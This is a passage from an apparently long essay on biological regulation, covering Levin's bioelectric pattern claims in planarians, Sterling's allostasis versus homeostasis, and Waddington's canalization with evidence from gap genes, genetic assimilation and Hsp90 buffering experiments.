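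The evidence on head shape is more favourable to Levin. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015) describes treating another planarian species with octanol, after which some worms grew heads shaped like those of other species. Popular Science's *Scientists Have Made Worms With Heads Resembling Other Species* reports that the heads returned to their normal shape after a couple of weeks. The worms may have kept their original target and corrected the error, but a process with only one stable head shape would also return to it, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl.

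Deer antlers are the hardest of these cases to explain with a simple switch. Levin points out that a wound to an antler can lead to an extra branch in the same place in later years, even though the deer sheds the wounded antler. Something in the deer must store the location of the wound, which requires more than two states. The location might be stored in a map of the antler or in a lasting change to the cells that grow that part of it.

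Levin and Resnik also argue from how easily researchers can control tissues. They cite an experiment in which a treatment during the first 24 hours led to a leg regrowing over a year and a half. For such a simple trigger to produce such a complex result, the cells must be able to carry out most of the regrowth themselves, but this does not show that they have a representation of the leg. Otsuki and colleagues also changed a cell's memory with a brief treatment, and they did so by studying a local circuit.

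In *Looking for keys in model organisms*, the philosopher Rorot (2026) regards Levin's informational reading of cells' electrical activity as an "interpretation-sketch", an incomplete translation that researchers can refine as they learn more. Rorot thinks the planarian experiments give this reading some independent support. But he warns that researchers who assign one function to one structure may overlook its other functions, or the contributions of other structures. The warning is useful for gap junctions, since blocking them may affect much more than a stored pattern.

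### Experiments that could decide

Researchers could cut a planarian's trunk into several pieces and graft them together in an order that nobody has tried. Before the worm regenerates, supporters of each account would write down what they expect it to grow. A local model would have to predict the position of every head and tail from the state of each piece and the signals between them. If the worm has a stored anatomy and its cells can still communicate, it should grow that anatomy even where the local model predicts an extra head. Levin's supporters would have to identify the target beforehand, perhaps from a voltage map, because otherwise they could count any result as the target.

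Editing the voltage pattern in detail would be even more informative. If voltage represents anatomy, a small change to one part of the pattern should produce a matching change in one part of the body, such as a longer head, and the worm should rebuild that change after each cut. If voltage is only a switch, most small changes should either disappear or cause the worm to develop one of a few familiar forms.

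*De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, a 2026 paper sympathetic to Levin's approach, predicts that breaking the connections between cells will impair regulation even if signalling within each area still works. The prediction is testable, but confirming it would not settle the dispute, because local accounts also rely on signals between cells. A tadpole experiment could test the more specific claim that facial organs position themselves using signals from the brain. If they do, moving the source of those signals should shift the organs' final positions correspondingly.

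## Whether the regulated target is fixed

Textbooks usually describe homeostasis as holding internal variables at constant values. In 1988 the biologists Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer argued that the body keeps changing these values, often in advance, to meet expected demands. They called this allostasis, meaning "stability through change".

Sterling became interested in the subject in the 1960s while canvassing in poor Black neighbourhoods of Cleveland, where many people who answered the door were partly paralysed by strokes. Eyer had evidence that strokes and high blood pressure accompany unemployment, segregation and other social disruption. If the body raises its blood pressure in anticipation of trouble, a high reading does not necessarily mean that an organ is faulty.

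Allostasis combines the claim that the target moves with the claim that the body acts before a deviation occurs. Either could be true of a regulator without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

### Blood pressure, insulin and fever

Sterling's chapter in *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation* (Schulkin, 2004) reproduces a 24-hour record of one healthy adult's blood pressure. Each reading gives the peak pressure during a heartbeat, followed by the lowest pressure between beats.

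| Situation | Pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|
| First two hours of the record | About 110/70 |
| Dozing in a lecture | 80/50 |
| After a jab with a pin | 150/70 |
| During sex | 170/90 |
| Asleep | About 70/40 |
| Lowest hour of sleep | 55/30 |

In the morning, blood pressure rose nearly to its level during sex and stayed high for hours. Sterling points out that it spent about as much time below its usual daytime level as above it. The changes also matched what the person was doing, whereas poor control would have left recognizable patterns, such as repeated overshooting.

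This is good evidence that the body doesn't hold blood pressure at one value, although it comes from a single person. It is weaker evidence of anticipation, because the jump after the pin was plainly a reaction.

Exercise shows why anticipation would help. Muscles receive about 1.2 litres of blood a minute at rest and about 22 at peak effort. They can store very little oxygen, so a regulator that responded only after a shortage began would act too late. A regulator that kept blood pressure at its resting level would even act in the wrong direction, slowing the heart as the pressure began to rise. According to Sterling, the brain overrides the reflexes that oppose the rise and, if the demand lasts, resets them to keep pressure near the new level.

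Insulin release is a clearer case of acting in advance. A pancreas in a dish releases insulin when it is exposed to glucose, but in a person, the sight, smell and taste of food trigger some insulin before any glucose from the meal reaches the blood. If the pancreas responded only to high blood sugar, the body would start to clear glucose from the blood only after the level had risen.

Blood sugar often dips just before a meal. Some researchers interpreted the dip as an error that makes an animal eat. *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation* (Ramsay and Woods, 2014) describes another interpretation, in which insulin released early lowers blood sugar before the meal raises it. On this view, the body briefly moves blood sugar away from its usual level to avoid a larger deviation later.

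The body's target temperature rises during a fever. Suppose an infection raises a person's target from 37 °C to 39 °C. At 38 °C they shiver and reach for a blanket, whereas they would sweat if the target were still 37 °C. The higher temperature makes the body less hospitable to the infection, so lowering it to 37 °C would undo a useful response.

Fever raises the temperature target after an infection has begun, so it is not evidence of anticipation. Insulin released before blood glucose rises is anticipatory, but it could serve a glucose target that never changes. Cannon reported a case in 1920 that may involve both anticipation and a changed target. Before a game, Harvard football players' blood sugar rose so high that glucose spilled into their urine. Sterling interprets this as preparation for intense effort, but the glucose in the urine was wasted, so the rise was probably larger than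 the players needed.

### Correcting a daily disturbance or preparing for it

Suppose something pushes a variable 16 units above its set point from noon until four o'clock every day. One regulator checks the error once an hour and adds half of it to its correction. At noon it has made no correction, so the error is 16. At one o'clock the correction is 8 and the error is 8. By four o'clock the correction has reached 15, but the disturbance has just ended, so the variable falls 15 units below its set point.

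A second regulator knows the schedule. It applies a correction of 16 at noon and removes it at four.

| Time | Error when reacting | Error when anticipating | Error when anticipating a disturbance that never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 16 | 0 | −16 |
| 1:00 | 8 | 0 | −16 |
| 2:00 | 4 | 0 | −16 |
| 3:00 | 2 | 0 | −16 |
| 4:00 | −15 | 0 | 0 |
| 5:00 | −7.5 | 0 | 0 |

The second regulator makes no errors on a normal day, but on a day without the disturbance it creates an error that the first would have avoided. A body that relies on predictions therefore still needs feedback to correct the wrong ones.

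An animal may inherit such a schedule, as part of an internal clock, or learn it. Suppose the second regulator starts with no correction and after each day changes the correction by half of that day's error. Its errors on successive days are 16, 8, 4 and 2. The first regulator goes through the same sequence every afternoon, but the second doesn't have to repeat it because it learns from its errors.

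*Allostasis* (2012), a later statement of the theory, calls error correction by feedback inherently inefficient and concludes that it cannot be the main way bodies regulate themselves. The example supports the claim of inefficiency when disturbances are predictable. But both regulators have the same set point, so anticipation can also hold a variable constant.

### Is allostasis a new idea?

Critics say that Sterling and Eyer attacked a view that physiologists had never held. *Homeostasis* explains that Cannon formed the word "homeostasis" from the Greek for "similar" instead of "same", and wrote that it meant a condition that may vary. Control theory in engineering also includes feedforward, or acting on advance information. The physiologist H. T. Hammel and colleagues had proposed an adjustable set point for body temperature in 1963, 25 years before Sterling and Eyer's paper.

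In 2004 the physiologist Roger Carpenter called allostasis a vague cluster of concepts that had always been part of homeostasis. He blamed teachers for presenting negative feedback as if it were the only kind of biological control. Day (2005), in *Defining stress as a prelude to mapping its neurocircuitry*, similarly argued that everything in allostasis follows from an accurate reading of homeostasis. Day also thought the new term distracted researchers from asking how a body distinguishes stressful challenges from ordinary ones.

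Day extended this criticism to "allostatic load", a term the neuroscientists Bruce McEwen and Eliot Stellar introduced in 1993 for the long-term harm from such adjustments. *Allostasis and allostatic load* (2000) explains that stress hormones help the body adapt in the short run but can speed up disease if the response lasts too long. Day asked whether the idea of homeostasis did not already imply that regulation can do harm.

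Sterling's critics are right about variation, but their case is weaker on anticipation. Ramsay and Woods find no discussion of learning or anticipation in Cannon's accounts of homeostasis, although Cannon knew that the brain can trigger digestive secretions before an animal eats. They think the concept of homeostasis can easily include anticipation. *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement* observes that critics have mostly answered Sterling's point about constancy, while few people dispute that the brain acts in advance.

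Sterling agreed that if allostasis meant only the stress response, it would be a fancy word for an old idea, but he wanted it to replace homeostasis as the main theory of regulation. In his view, a blood pressure of 110/70 is the pressure that meets the most frequent level of demand, not a set point. He also resisted describing fever as a shifted set point, because temperature responds to signals that keep changing.

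He thought this difference mattered for medicine. If blood pressure is high because the brain predicts trouble, the body will resist drugs that lower it, and changing the person's circumstances may work better. He cited a diabetic girl who had been hospitalized 23 times in two years for a dangerous build-up of acids in her blood. Drugs that block stress signals had not helped, but the relapses stopped after therapists taught her parents to settle their disagreements directly instead of through her. The case suggests that family conflict can affect a child's metabolism, but it does not show that set points are the wrong way to describe the result, since conflict could move a set point.

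Bich and Menatti (2025), in *Homeostasis and Health*, report that researchers still disagree about whether they need new concepts or a broader idea of homeostasis. They favour the broader idea, following *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, in which Bechtel and Bich trace the narrow version to Wiener and the other cyberneticists. Bechtel and Bich read Bernard and Cannon as holding that regulation serves to maintain the conditions in which organs and tissues can work. *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction*, a 2026 proposal for teaching physiology, calls the choice between homeostasis and allostasis a false dichotomy, because a thermostat works the same way whether it is set to 37 °C or 39 °C.

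Burggren and Wang (2026), in *Beyond canonical homeostasis*, argue that some variables are sometimes not regulated at all. Nearly 80 percent of the publications they found on homeostasis involve mammals, which they think has made tight control look more common than it is. When a freshwater turtle stays underwater for almost three hours, its arterial oxygen pressure can change by more than 100 mmHg while the turtle remains healthy. That change is about equal to a resting person's total arterial oxygen pressure.

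### Set points as expectations

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle restates regulation in terms of probability. It treats an organism as having a model of the states it expects to be in and acting to avoid states that are improbable under that model. The improbability of a state is called its "surprise", and free energy is never lower than the surprise.

For example, suppose the model expects body temperature to follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The surprise of a temperature x is then

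(x − m)²/(2s²) + a constant

If m is 37 °C and s is 0.5 °C, a temperature of 38 °C adds 2 to the surprise. If an infection raises m to 39 °C, the normal 37 °C adds 8, and shivering reduces the surprise by warming the body. The expected temperature acts as a set point, and allostasis means changing that expectation. The wiki entry *allostatic regulation* describes the brain as acting to fulfil such predictions before deviations occur.

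This puts anticipation and moving targets into one formula. But we still need to find out what the organism expects, and because m is adjustable, the formula can fit a fever, a healthy temperature or a chronic disease equally well.

### What stays constant when the target moves

A moving target makes it hard to identify a system's goal from what the system converges on. An observer who recorded only blood pressure would see it range from 55/30 to 170/90 and might conclude that it had no target.

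One solution is to include the circumstances in the target. Flint's configurations already cover the whole system, so the target set could contain combinations such as 37 °C without an infection and 39 °C with one. This set is still small compared with all possible combinations. But an observer who can redraw the target after every reading can make any record fit. To avoid this, the rule linking circumstances to targets has to predict readings the observer has not yet seen.

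Another solution is to look for a more general target that stays constant. Sterling proposes that this target is good performance with the least strain on the body. A blood pressure of 170/90 all day would supply active muscles but strain the heart and arteries, while 55/30 would cause little strain but be far too low for running. During hard exercise, the body temporarily gives priority to the muscles, and the kidneys' share of the heart's output falls from about 20 percent to 1 percent. This drop would look like a failure to someone who monitored only the kidneys.

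This is close to the engineer's sense of optimization, as in the factory that makes more nails for the same money. But it is hard to test, because an observer would need a common scale for energy, wear and the risk of being too slow.

Bich and Menatti suggest that viability, the organism's ability to keep living, stays constant. This explains why so many variables can change together. But staying alive is not enough alone for convergence in Flint's sense, so the observer still has to find a narrower set of states that the organism returns to.

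Burggren and Wang describe a third possibility, constancy of function. As a blue crab moves from the sea into fresher water, the salt concentration of its blood at first falls with that of the water, and in more dilute water the crab only partly resists the fall. In fresh water its blood is 55 percent as concentrated as in the sea, yet the crab can stay active for weeks. It cannot reproduce there, so whether its function has stayed constant depends on which functions we count.

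### Telling a new target from a failure

A high temperature could mean that the target has moved or that the body has failed to maintain the old one. The physiologist Christopher Gordon calls the first a "regulated" change and the second a "forced" change. Ramsay and Woods explain that to tell them apart, we have to observe what the body does as well as its temperature.

| Cause of the high temperature | What the body does | What happens if we cool it slightly |
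|---|---|---|
| The target has risen, as in a fever | Shivers and seeks warmth until it reaches the new level | It warms itself up again |
| A hot room has forced the temperature up | Sweats and seeks somewhere cooler | It accepts the cooling |
| Regulation has stopped | Neither helps nor opposes the change | It stays cooler or drifts with the surroundings |

A dehydrated animal may let its temperature rise instead of sweating or panting, because losing water would make its blood too concentrated. From the rise alone, we might wrongly conclude that its temperature control had failed. If the animal started to sweat after a drink, we would know that the control still worked.

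The test also assumes that the body's responses all act in the same direction. In a 1973 experiment, researchers warmed either the spinal cord or the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps regulate temperature, and cooled the other. Opposing responses occurred at the same time. The psychologist Evelyn Satinoff concluded that each response has its own controller. If so, the body may have several targets for one variable, and they need not be the same.

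Intermittent control is harder to recognize. A diving turtle does not correct its falling oxygen until it surfaces, so for hours it resembles an animal whose regulation has failed. Burggren and Wang write that researchers have not yet identified specific criteria for distinguishing intermittent control from failed regulation. They suggest measuring whether the strength of feedback changes over time and whether it switches off and on in a regular way. A turtle that reliably surfaced before its oxygen became dangerously low would still be regulating its oxygen, but within very wide limits.

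Even a clear result would not show that the new target is good for the organism. If a person's blood pressure is always high and their body raises it again whenever a drug lowers it, the body is defending the high pressure, even though that pressure may be damaging their arteries.

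## Canalization and whether development was selected to resist disturbance

A body can keep returning its blood pressure to a level that damages its arteries, so a reliable return to some state does not prove that natural selection favoured the return. Embryos raise the same problem, because they usually reach their normal form despite disturbances. Waddington thought that selection had produced this resistance, but other biologists think that much of it arises in any complicated network of genes, whether or not it was ever an advantage.

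### Valleys and paths

Waddington introduced the concept of canalization in 1942, partly because embryos form distinct tissues without intermediate types, and partly because normal animals vary much less in appearance than most mutants do.

In 1957 Waddington drew development as a ball rolling down a hillside with branching valleys. The ball is the current state of some part of the embryo, each fork is a choice between fates, and the bottom of each valley is a finished tissue. If something pushes the ball up the side of a valley, the ball rolls back toward the floor. He drew ropes underneath the hillside that pull the surface into shape and are tied to pegs that stand for genes. Many ropes hold each valley in place, so a change to one gene may hardly alter the valley.

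Waddington called a stable path of this kind a chreod, and the return to it homeorhesis. Suppose some quantity in an embryo normally rises by one unit an hour, and a disturbance at hour 4 knocks it down from 4 units to zero. If the gap between the embryo and its normal path halves every hour, the quantity is 3 at hour 5, 5 at hour 6 and 6.5 at hour 7. A homeostatic variable would have returned towards 4, but this quantity approaches a path that keeps rising.

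This embryo also catches up with its schedule. A system can instead return to the normal sequence of states but remain behind schedule, as Bertalanffy's growth equation predicts for an underfed rat. Catching up matters when the next stage of development starts at a fixed time and needs the previous one to be finished.

The landscape resembles a map of basins of attraction, but it does not specify which quantities the ball's position represents or what makes the sides of a valley steep. To find out, biologists had to measure the same molecules in many embryos.

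### Gap genes in the fly embryo

Bicoid concentration is highest at the front of a fruit fly embryo, and this gradient helps control the gap genes, including *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *giant* and *knirps*. These genes are active in broad bands across the embryo and help lay out its segments.

In the simplest version of positional information, a band would end wherever Bicoid fell to a certain concentration, so the borders would vary as much as the gradient does. For example, if the concentration halves over every 15 percent of the embryo's length, an embryo with a fifth more Bicoid than normal would have its borders about 4 percent of its length too far back.

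Surkova, Spirov and colleagues (2009), in *Canalization of Gene Expression in the Drosophila Blastoderm*, measured both kinds of variation. In 88 embryos, the place where Bicoid fell to the level typical of a *hunchback* border had a standard deviation of 4.6 percent of the embryo's length. The border itself, which they measured in other embryos just before the next stage of development, had a standard deviation of only 1.0 percent. (Later researchers usually cite this work under the name of its first author, Manu.)

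To explain the difference, they built a model in which the gap genes regulate one another and also respond to proteins from the mother. They ran it 88 times, once with each embryo's Bicoid gradient, and the *hunchback* border varied by 1.3 percent. When they removed the other gap genes' effects on *hunchback*, the variation rose to 4.3 percent, almost as high as Bicoid's. In the model, repression by *Krüppel* and *knirps* kept the border steadier. Surkova and colleagues then examined real embryos that lacked both genes and found that the border varied more.

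The figure of 4.6 percent is probably too high, because measuring preserved embryos adds some error. Another team found variation of about 2 percent in the Bicoid of living embryos, and argued that Bicoid alone could place the border accurately if the Hunchback protein spread between neighbouring nuclei and averaged out their errors. But 2 percent is still about twice the variation of the border, and the border moves in embryos that lack *giant* or *Krüppel*. The experiment with mutant embryos is the best evidence here, because it does not depend on exactly how variable Bicoid is.

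A companion paper, *Canalization of Gene Expression and Domain Shifts in the Drosophila Blastoderm* (Surkova, Spirov and colleagues, 2009), treats the state of each nucleus as a point with four coordinates, one for the concentration of each gap protein. It calculates where each nucleus would end up from a realistic range of starting points. To keep the problem manageable, the model ignores the movement of proteins between nuclei, but it still produces the bands in the right order.

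They found two kinds of attractor, with the change from one to the other 53 percent of the way from the front of the embryo to the back. In front of this position, the state of each nucleus approaches a fixed point. Behind it, states from different starting points approach a curve and then move along it. The curve resembles the floor of one of Waddington's valleys, since differences across it shrink while development continues along it. Movement along the curve also explains why the rear bands shift forward as the embryo develops, which would be hard to explain with fixed points alone. *A damped oscillator imposes temporal order on posterior gap gene expression* instead describes the rear region as an oscillation that dies away, but its trajectories also stay mostly within a small part of the available space.

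An attractor guarantees convergence only in the long run, but the fly embryo has about 100 minutes to converge. The measurements indicate this is long enough for much of the variation to disappear. The standard deviation of the peak level of *Krüppel* fell from 33.0 to 17.4, in the units of the measurements, between 47 and 3 minutes before the embryo starts to fold into layers.

The gap genes are a good example of convergence that biologists have measured and explained. But the explanation does not establish whether selection favoured these interactions because they reduce variation. Selection may have favoured them because they help to place the bands, which an embryo needs in any case.

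### Flies that lost a vein

Waddington's argument about selection relied partly on an experiment with fruit flies. A fly's wing has long veins joined by short crossveins, and heating a pupa at the right age can stop one of these from forming properly. Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, describes an attempt to make this response to heat hereditary:

1. He heated pupae of a wild strain from Edinburgh to 40 °C for four hours. The strain normally produced no flies with a broken crossvein, but 34 percent of the heated ones had at least a gap in it. He called all of these flies "crossveinless".
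2. He bred one line only from crossveinless flies and another only from flies with normal wings, and he heated the pupae of both lines in every generation.
3. He also raised some of the first line's offspring without heating them. None were crossveinless until generation 14, when a few appeared. By generation 16 they made up 1 to 2 percent.
4. He bred from these unheated crossveinless flies and selected among their descendants. In the four best lines, between 67 and 95 percent of the flies were crossveinless at an ordinary 25 °C.

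Waddington called this process genetic assimilation. The table gives the share of heated flies that were crossveinless in each line.

| Generation | Bred from crossveinless flies | Bred from normal flies |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 34% | 34% |
| 5 | 62% | 34% |
| 10 | 71% | 24% |
| 14 | 79% | 8% |
| 16 | 85% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 23% |
| 23 | 97% | 14% |

Part of the increase by generation 5 came from a change in method, not from selection. Waddington had found that heat worked best on pupae 21 to 23 hours old and stopped using younger ones, which raised the figures in both lines. He could not explain why the second line partly recovered its sensitivity after generation 16.

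### Why the flies did not inherit the effect of heat

The difference between the two lines is evidence that the flies did not inherit an acquired character, although the result looks as if heat had changed the parents and they had passed the change on. Waddington heated both lines, so if heat had produced a hereditary tendency to lose the crossvein, the tendency should have increased in both. It rose in the line where he bred from affected flies and fell, at least for the first 16 generations, in the line where he rejected them.

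He also doubted that heat had caused new mutations. Crosses showed that several genes contributed to the trait, so heat would have had to cause many suitable mutations in many flies within a few generations. There was also no reason to think that losing a crossvein helps a fly survive heat. Waddington had picked the trait arbitrarily from several abnormalities the heat produced.

His own explanation was that the original flies already carried relevant variants, but no fly had enough of them to lose the crossvein at normal temperatures. A simplified example shows how this could work. Suppose there are ten places in the genome where a fly may carry a variant that adds one point to its tendency to lose the crossvein. A fly loses the crossvein if it reaches nine points. Heating the pupa adds five points, so a heated fly needs only four variants. If each variant is equally common and flies carry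 them independently, the results are as follows:

| Share of flies with each variant | Crossveinless after heating | Crossveinless without heating |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | About 1 in 7,000 |
| 50% | 83% | 1% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 74% |

These percentages are close to Waddington's, although I chose the numbers of points so that they would be.

The match is therefore no evidence that ten genes were involved, but the example shows that selection can produce the trait without new mutations. At first, hardly any fly has nine of the variants, so the trait seems absent from unheated flies. Heat lets a breeder see which flies have more of the variants than average. After enough breeding from those flies, many descendants have nine or more.

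Biologists call such variants cryptic genetic variation, meaning inherited differences that have little or no visible effect under normal conditions. If assimilation depends on them, it should fail in inbred flies, which are genetically almost identical. *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics* quotes Waddington's later report that all his attempts with inbred lines had failed.

In *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment with a different effect of heat, extra wing veins. They used four inbred lines and a mixed population made by crossing them. The mixed population assimilated the trait, and with further selection every fly had it. One inbred line also assimilated it, another never did, and the other two died out after three generations of heating.

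Sabarís and colleagues attribute the response of the inbred line that succeeded to existing variants too, although that line seems to contradict Waddington. Presumably some variation had survived the inbreeding. The researchers also bred from flies that had grown extra veins without heating, and the trait spread in those lines too. Heat therefore helps reveal the variants but is not necessary for creating them.

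Waddington also claimed that selection stabilizes the new path, so that development follows it more reliably. His experiment gives this claim little support. He looked for a distinction between genes that switch development onto the new path and genes that keep it there, but found little evidence of one. In the example with ten variants, nothing stabilizes development, and the variants stay hidden because few flies have enough of them.

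### Hsp90 as a possible buffer

Researchers can look for buffering more directly by disabling something that might provide it. The leading candidate is Hsp90, a protein that helps many other proteins fold into their working shapes. Heat and other stresses damage proteins, which can leave less Hsp90 available for its normal tasks.

Flies with two defective copies of the gene for Hsp90 usually die, but those with one can survive. In 1998 Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist reported that some flies with one defective copy had deformed wings, eyes or legs. *Organismal Roles of Hsp90* explains that the part affected depended on the fly's other genes. When Rutherford and Lindquist bred from deformed flies, the deformities continued in later generations. They proposed that Hsp90 is an evolutionary "capacitor", which stores variation in normal times and releases it under stress.

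Most traits that appear this way in animals are harmful, so critics doubted that they could help a species adapt. Carey, Gorman and Rutherford (2006), in *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change*, tested this with six closely related lines of flies that they had selected for or against a deformed eye. The trait was up to 120 times as common in some lines as in others, but the lines did not differ measurably in viability, lifespan or competitive fitness. This suggests that such a trait need not be harmful, at least in a laboratory, but not that it is useful.

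In 2002 Christine Queitsch and colleagues treated thale cress, a small plant that geneticists often study, with a drug that blocks Hsp90. Different varieties tended to develop different abnormalities. For example, one often produced dwarf plants with dark, curled leaves, and another often had misplaced seed leaves.

In *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* (2016), Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues raise a problem with such evidence from plants. In some inbred lines, the abnormalities typical of each line also appeared without the drug, though less often and more mildly. Hsp90 may therefore have been suppressing chance differences among plants of the same line instead of hiding genetic differences between lines.

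### Beetles with small eyes

In *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025) went further than the work on flies by tracing a trait in red flour beetles to a particular gene and testing whether the trait is useful. They temporarily reduced the activity of the main Hsp90 gene in male pupae. Among 757 of these beetles' grandchildren, 32 had unusually small eyes, which nobody had seen in this stock before. All 32 came from two of the 15 families, where about a quarter of the beetles had small eyes.

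A drug that blocks Hsp90 had the same effect. At the higher dose, 39 of 764 offspring of treated beetles had small eyes. Two repeats of the experiment also produced the trait, but in less than 1 percent of the grandchildren. The affected adults' eyes had less than half the normal area and about 75 percent fewer of the units that make up an insect's eye.

Sayed and colleagues then crossed small-eyed beetles from the two kinds of treatment, and all the offspring had small eyes. The treatments had therefore almost certainly exposed the same variant. Both are unlikely to have caused the same new mutation, so the variant was probably already present in the stock.

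Genome sequencing linked the trait to a region that includes *atonal*, a gene involved in eye development. When the experimenters reduced *atonal*'s activity in normal larvae, many grew into adults with the same small eyes. They did not find the exact variant, but it probably affects the gene's activity, because none of the differences they found in the gene would change its protein.

Under constant light, pairs of small-eyed beetles averaged 24.3 offspring, compared with 18.3 for their normal-eyed siblings. With normal days and nights, the averages were 21.0 and 20.4, too close to count as a difference. A hidden variant can therefore be useful in unusual conditions.

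The evidence that Hsp90 had been hiding the variant is weaker. When two normal-eyed beetles each carry one copy of a recessive variant, about a quarter of their offspring should get two copies and show the trait, even with normal Hsp90. In the two affected families, roughly a quarter of the offspring had small eyes. The small-eyed lines also kept their small eyes for generations after their Hsp90 returned to normal. Perhaps the variant had stayed hidden mostly because it was rare and recessive.

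Two results still support a role for Hsp90. The trait appeared after treatment in four separate experiments, and halving the activity of the Hsp90 gene reduced the activity of *atonal* by about 70 percent. Sayed and colleagues think that inherited changes in how cells package their DNA also contribute, because drugs that alter this packaging restored normal eyes in up to a third of the offspring of small-eyed beetles.

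### Did selection favour buffering for its own sake?

Waddington's view seems almost obvious at first. If individuals close to the typical form survive best (stabilizing selection), anything that keeps development close to that form should spread.

The argument that development was selected to resist disturbance is stronger for environmental disturbances than for mutations. Every embryo experiences changes in temperature or nutrition, so protection against them is useful in every generation. Protection against mutations helps only individuals that carry harmful ones, and strong stabilizing selection removes those individuals. In a model by Günter Wagner and colleagues, stronger selection therefore increases buffering against mutations only up to a point, beyond which too little genetic variation remains for the buffering to help much.

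Protection against mutations could instead be a side effect of selection for protection against the environment. Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington's canalization revisited*, mention a model of folded RNA molecules in which selection for shapes that resist small changes in conditions also produced shapes that resist mutation.

Siegal and Bergman's own model goes further, because buffering evolves in it even when no particular form is best. Each simulated individual has ten genes that can activate or repress one another. If s_j is the activity of gene j, from −1 for fully off to +1 for fully on, and w_ij is its effect on gene i, then at each step

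new activity of gene i = f(w_i1 s_1 + w_i2 s_2 + … + w_i10 s_10)

The function f turns a positive total into an activity close to +1 and a negative total into one close to −1. Development repeats this step until the activities settle. If they have not settled after 100 steps, the individual dies.

In such a network, many mutations have no effect because they do not change the sign of a total. Suppose two active genes contribute +2 and +1 to a third. If a mutation changes the +1 to −1, the total falls from 3 to 1 and the third gene stays on. If the contributions were instead +0.5 and +1, the same mutation would make the total −0.5 and turn the third gene off.

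Siegal and Bergman let populations of 500 individuals evolve for 400 generations. They measured buffering by changing one connection at a time and recording how far the final activities moved. As expected, mutations came to have smaller effects when selection favoured a particular final state. But this also happened when every stable final state was equally good, although the population's final states then drifted far from where they started.

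Buffering may evolve partly because parents whose offspring more often develop stably leave more descendants. Siegal and Bergman removed this advantage by letting each pair keep reproducing until one offspring developed stably, and buffering still evolved. It became strongest in networks with many connections. In those with three-quarters of the possible connections, the share of mutations that left development stable rose from 73 to 95 percent.

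The model still includes selection, because individuals that fail to reach a stable form die, but it does not favor any particular stable form. Siegal and Bergman admit that it is hard to imagine a natural case in which any stable form would be good enough. They conclude, more realistically, that selection for stability and selection for a particular form act together, and that selection for stability may produce most of the canalization. The model has only ten genes, leaves out environmental change, and treats a mutation as replacing a connection's strength with a random new value, so it shows that this explanation is possible but not how important it is in real embryos.

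### When hidden variation looks like buffering

Another reason to doubt that Hsp90 evolved as a buffer is that finding genetic differences when a protein is blocked does not show that the protein suppresses the effects of mutations in general. Selection has already removed many of the mutations whose effects the protein did not suppress.

Suppose a mutation changes some trait by −3, 0 or +3 units when Hsp90 is working, and by −2, 0 or +2 when it is blocked. If the two effects are independent, all nine combinations are equally common. Hsp90 then increases the average size of a mutation's effect, which is the opposite of buffering.

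Now suppose that stabilizing selection removes every individual whose trait differs from normal while Hsp90 is working. Only three of the nine kinds survive:

| | Trait changes with Hsp90 working | Trait changes with Hsp90 blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All new mutations | −3, 0, +3 | −2, 0, +2 |
| Mutations that survive selection | 0 | −2, 0, +2 |

A researcher who studied only the surviving population would see no variation until the drug revealed it and might conclude that Hsp90 had been hiding it. *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map* similarly warns that variation in existing populations may be biased toward evidence of buffering.

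### Testing mutations that selection has not filtered

Testing how Hsp90 affects new mutations requires mutations that selection has had little chance to remove. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues used 94 lines of yeast descended from one ancestor. Earlier researchers had restarted each line 100 times from a single, randomly chosen colony. Over about 2,000 generations, the lines therefore kept many mutations that competition would otherwise have eliminated.

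Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues grew each line with and without a low dose of a drug that blocks Hsp90. They photographed the cells, measured 132 features such as the position of the nucleus, and combined these into 29 measures of cell shape. If Hsp90 buffers new mutations, blocking it should have made the lines differ more from one another.

Instead, the lines became significantly more alike on seven of the 29 measures and significantly more different on none. A second Hsp90 inhibitor with an unrelated structure changed the cells in nearly the same way, so the result was probably not a side effect of the first drug.

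They repeated the experiment with four collections of yeast from breweries and natural habitats, whose variants had already survived selection. Blocking Hsp90 tended to increase the differences between these strains, as earlier studies of other species had found. We would expect this contrast if selection had kept the variants whose effects Hsp90 happens to hide.

Another explanation was that the ancestor of the 94 lines had an unusual response to the drug. To check this, Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues tested 78 offspring of a cross between two very different strains. Selection had already acted on most of the individual variants in these offspring, but not on their new combinations. Blocking Hsp90 again tended to make the lines more alike.

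In all the collections, however, changes in the overall amount of variation were a small part of the drug's effect. More often, the drug changed how the strains ranked on a trait. For example, a strain with an unusually central nucleus might have an unusually off-centre one after treatment. Hsp90 mostly changes which mutations matter, so neither "buffer" nor its opposite describes it well.

*The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* instead interprets the yeast results as evidence that long stabilizing selection makes natural populations robust. This is reasonable if "robust" means only that the variants already in a population have little effect under normal conditions. But it does not rescue the claim the experiment tested, that Hsp90 protects organisms from new mutations in general.

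The results also do not rule out that Hsp90 protects organisms from particular mutations. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* describes a worm mutation that causes abnormal larvae. About 70 percent of embryos with low levels of Hsp90 were abnormal, and high levels greatly reduced the harm. In the fungus *Candida albicans*, by contrast, Hsp90 helps mutations have an effect, since lowering its activity reduced the number of new drug-resistant mutants.

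### Convergence that selection may not have favoured

If selection favoured buffering for its own sake, the traits that matter most for survival should usually be the best protected. If buffering comes from the structure of gene networks, it should depend more on a network's connections than on the trait's importance. Siegal and Bergman cite earlier work in which a trait's sensitivity to mutation did not seem to depend on how much the trait affected fitness. This is only weak evidence for the second explanation, because Wagner's model predicts that very strong selection need not produce the most buffering.

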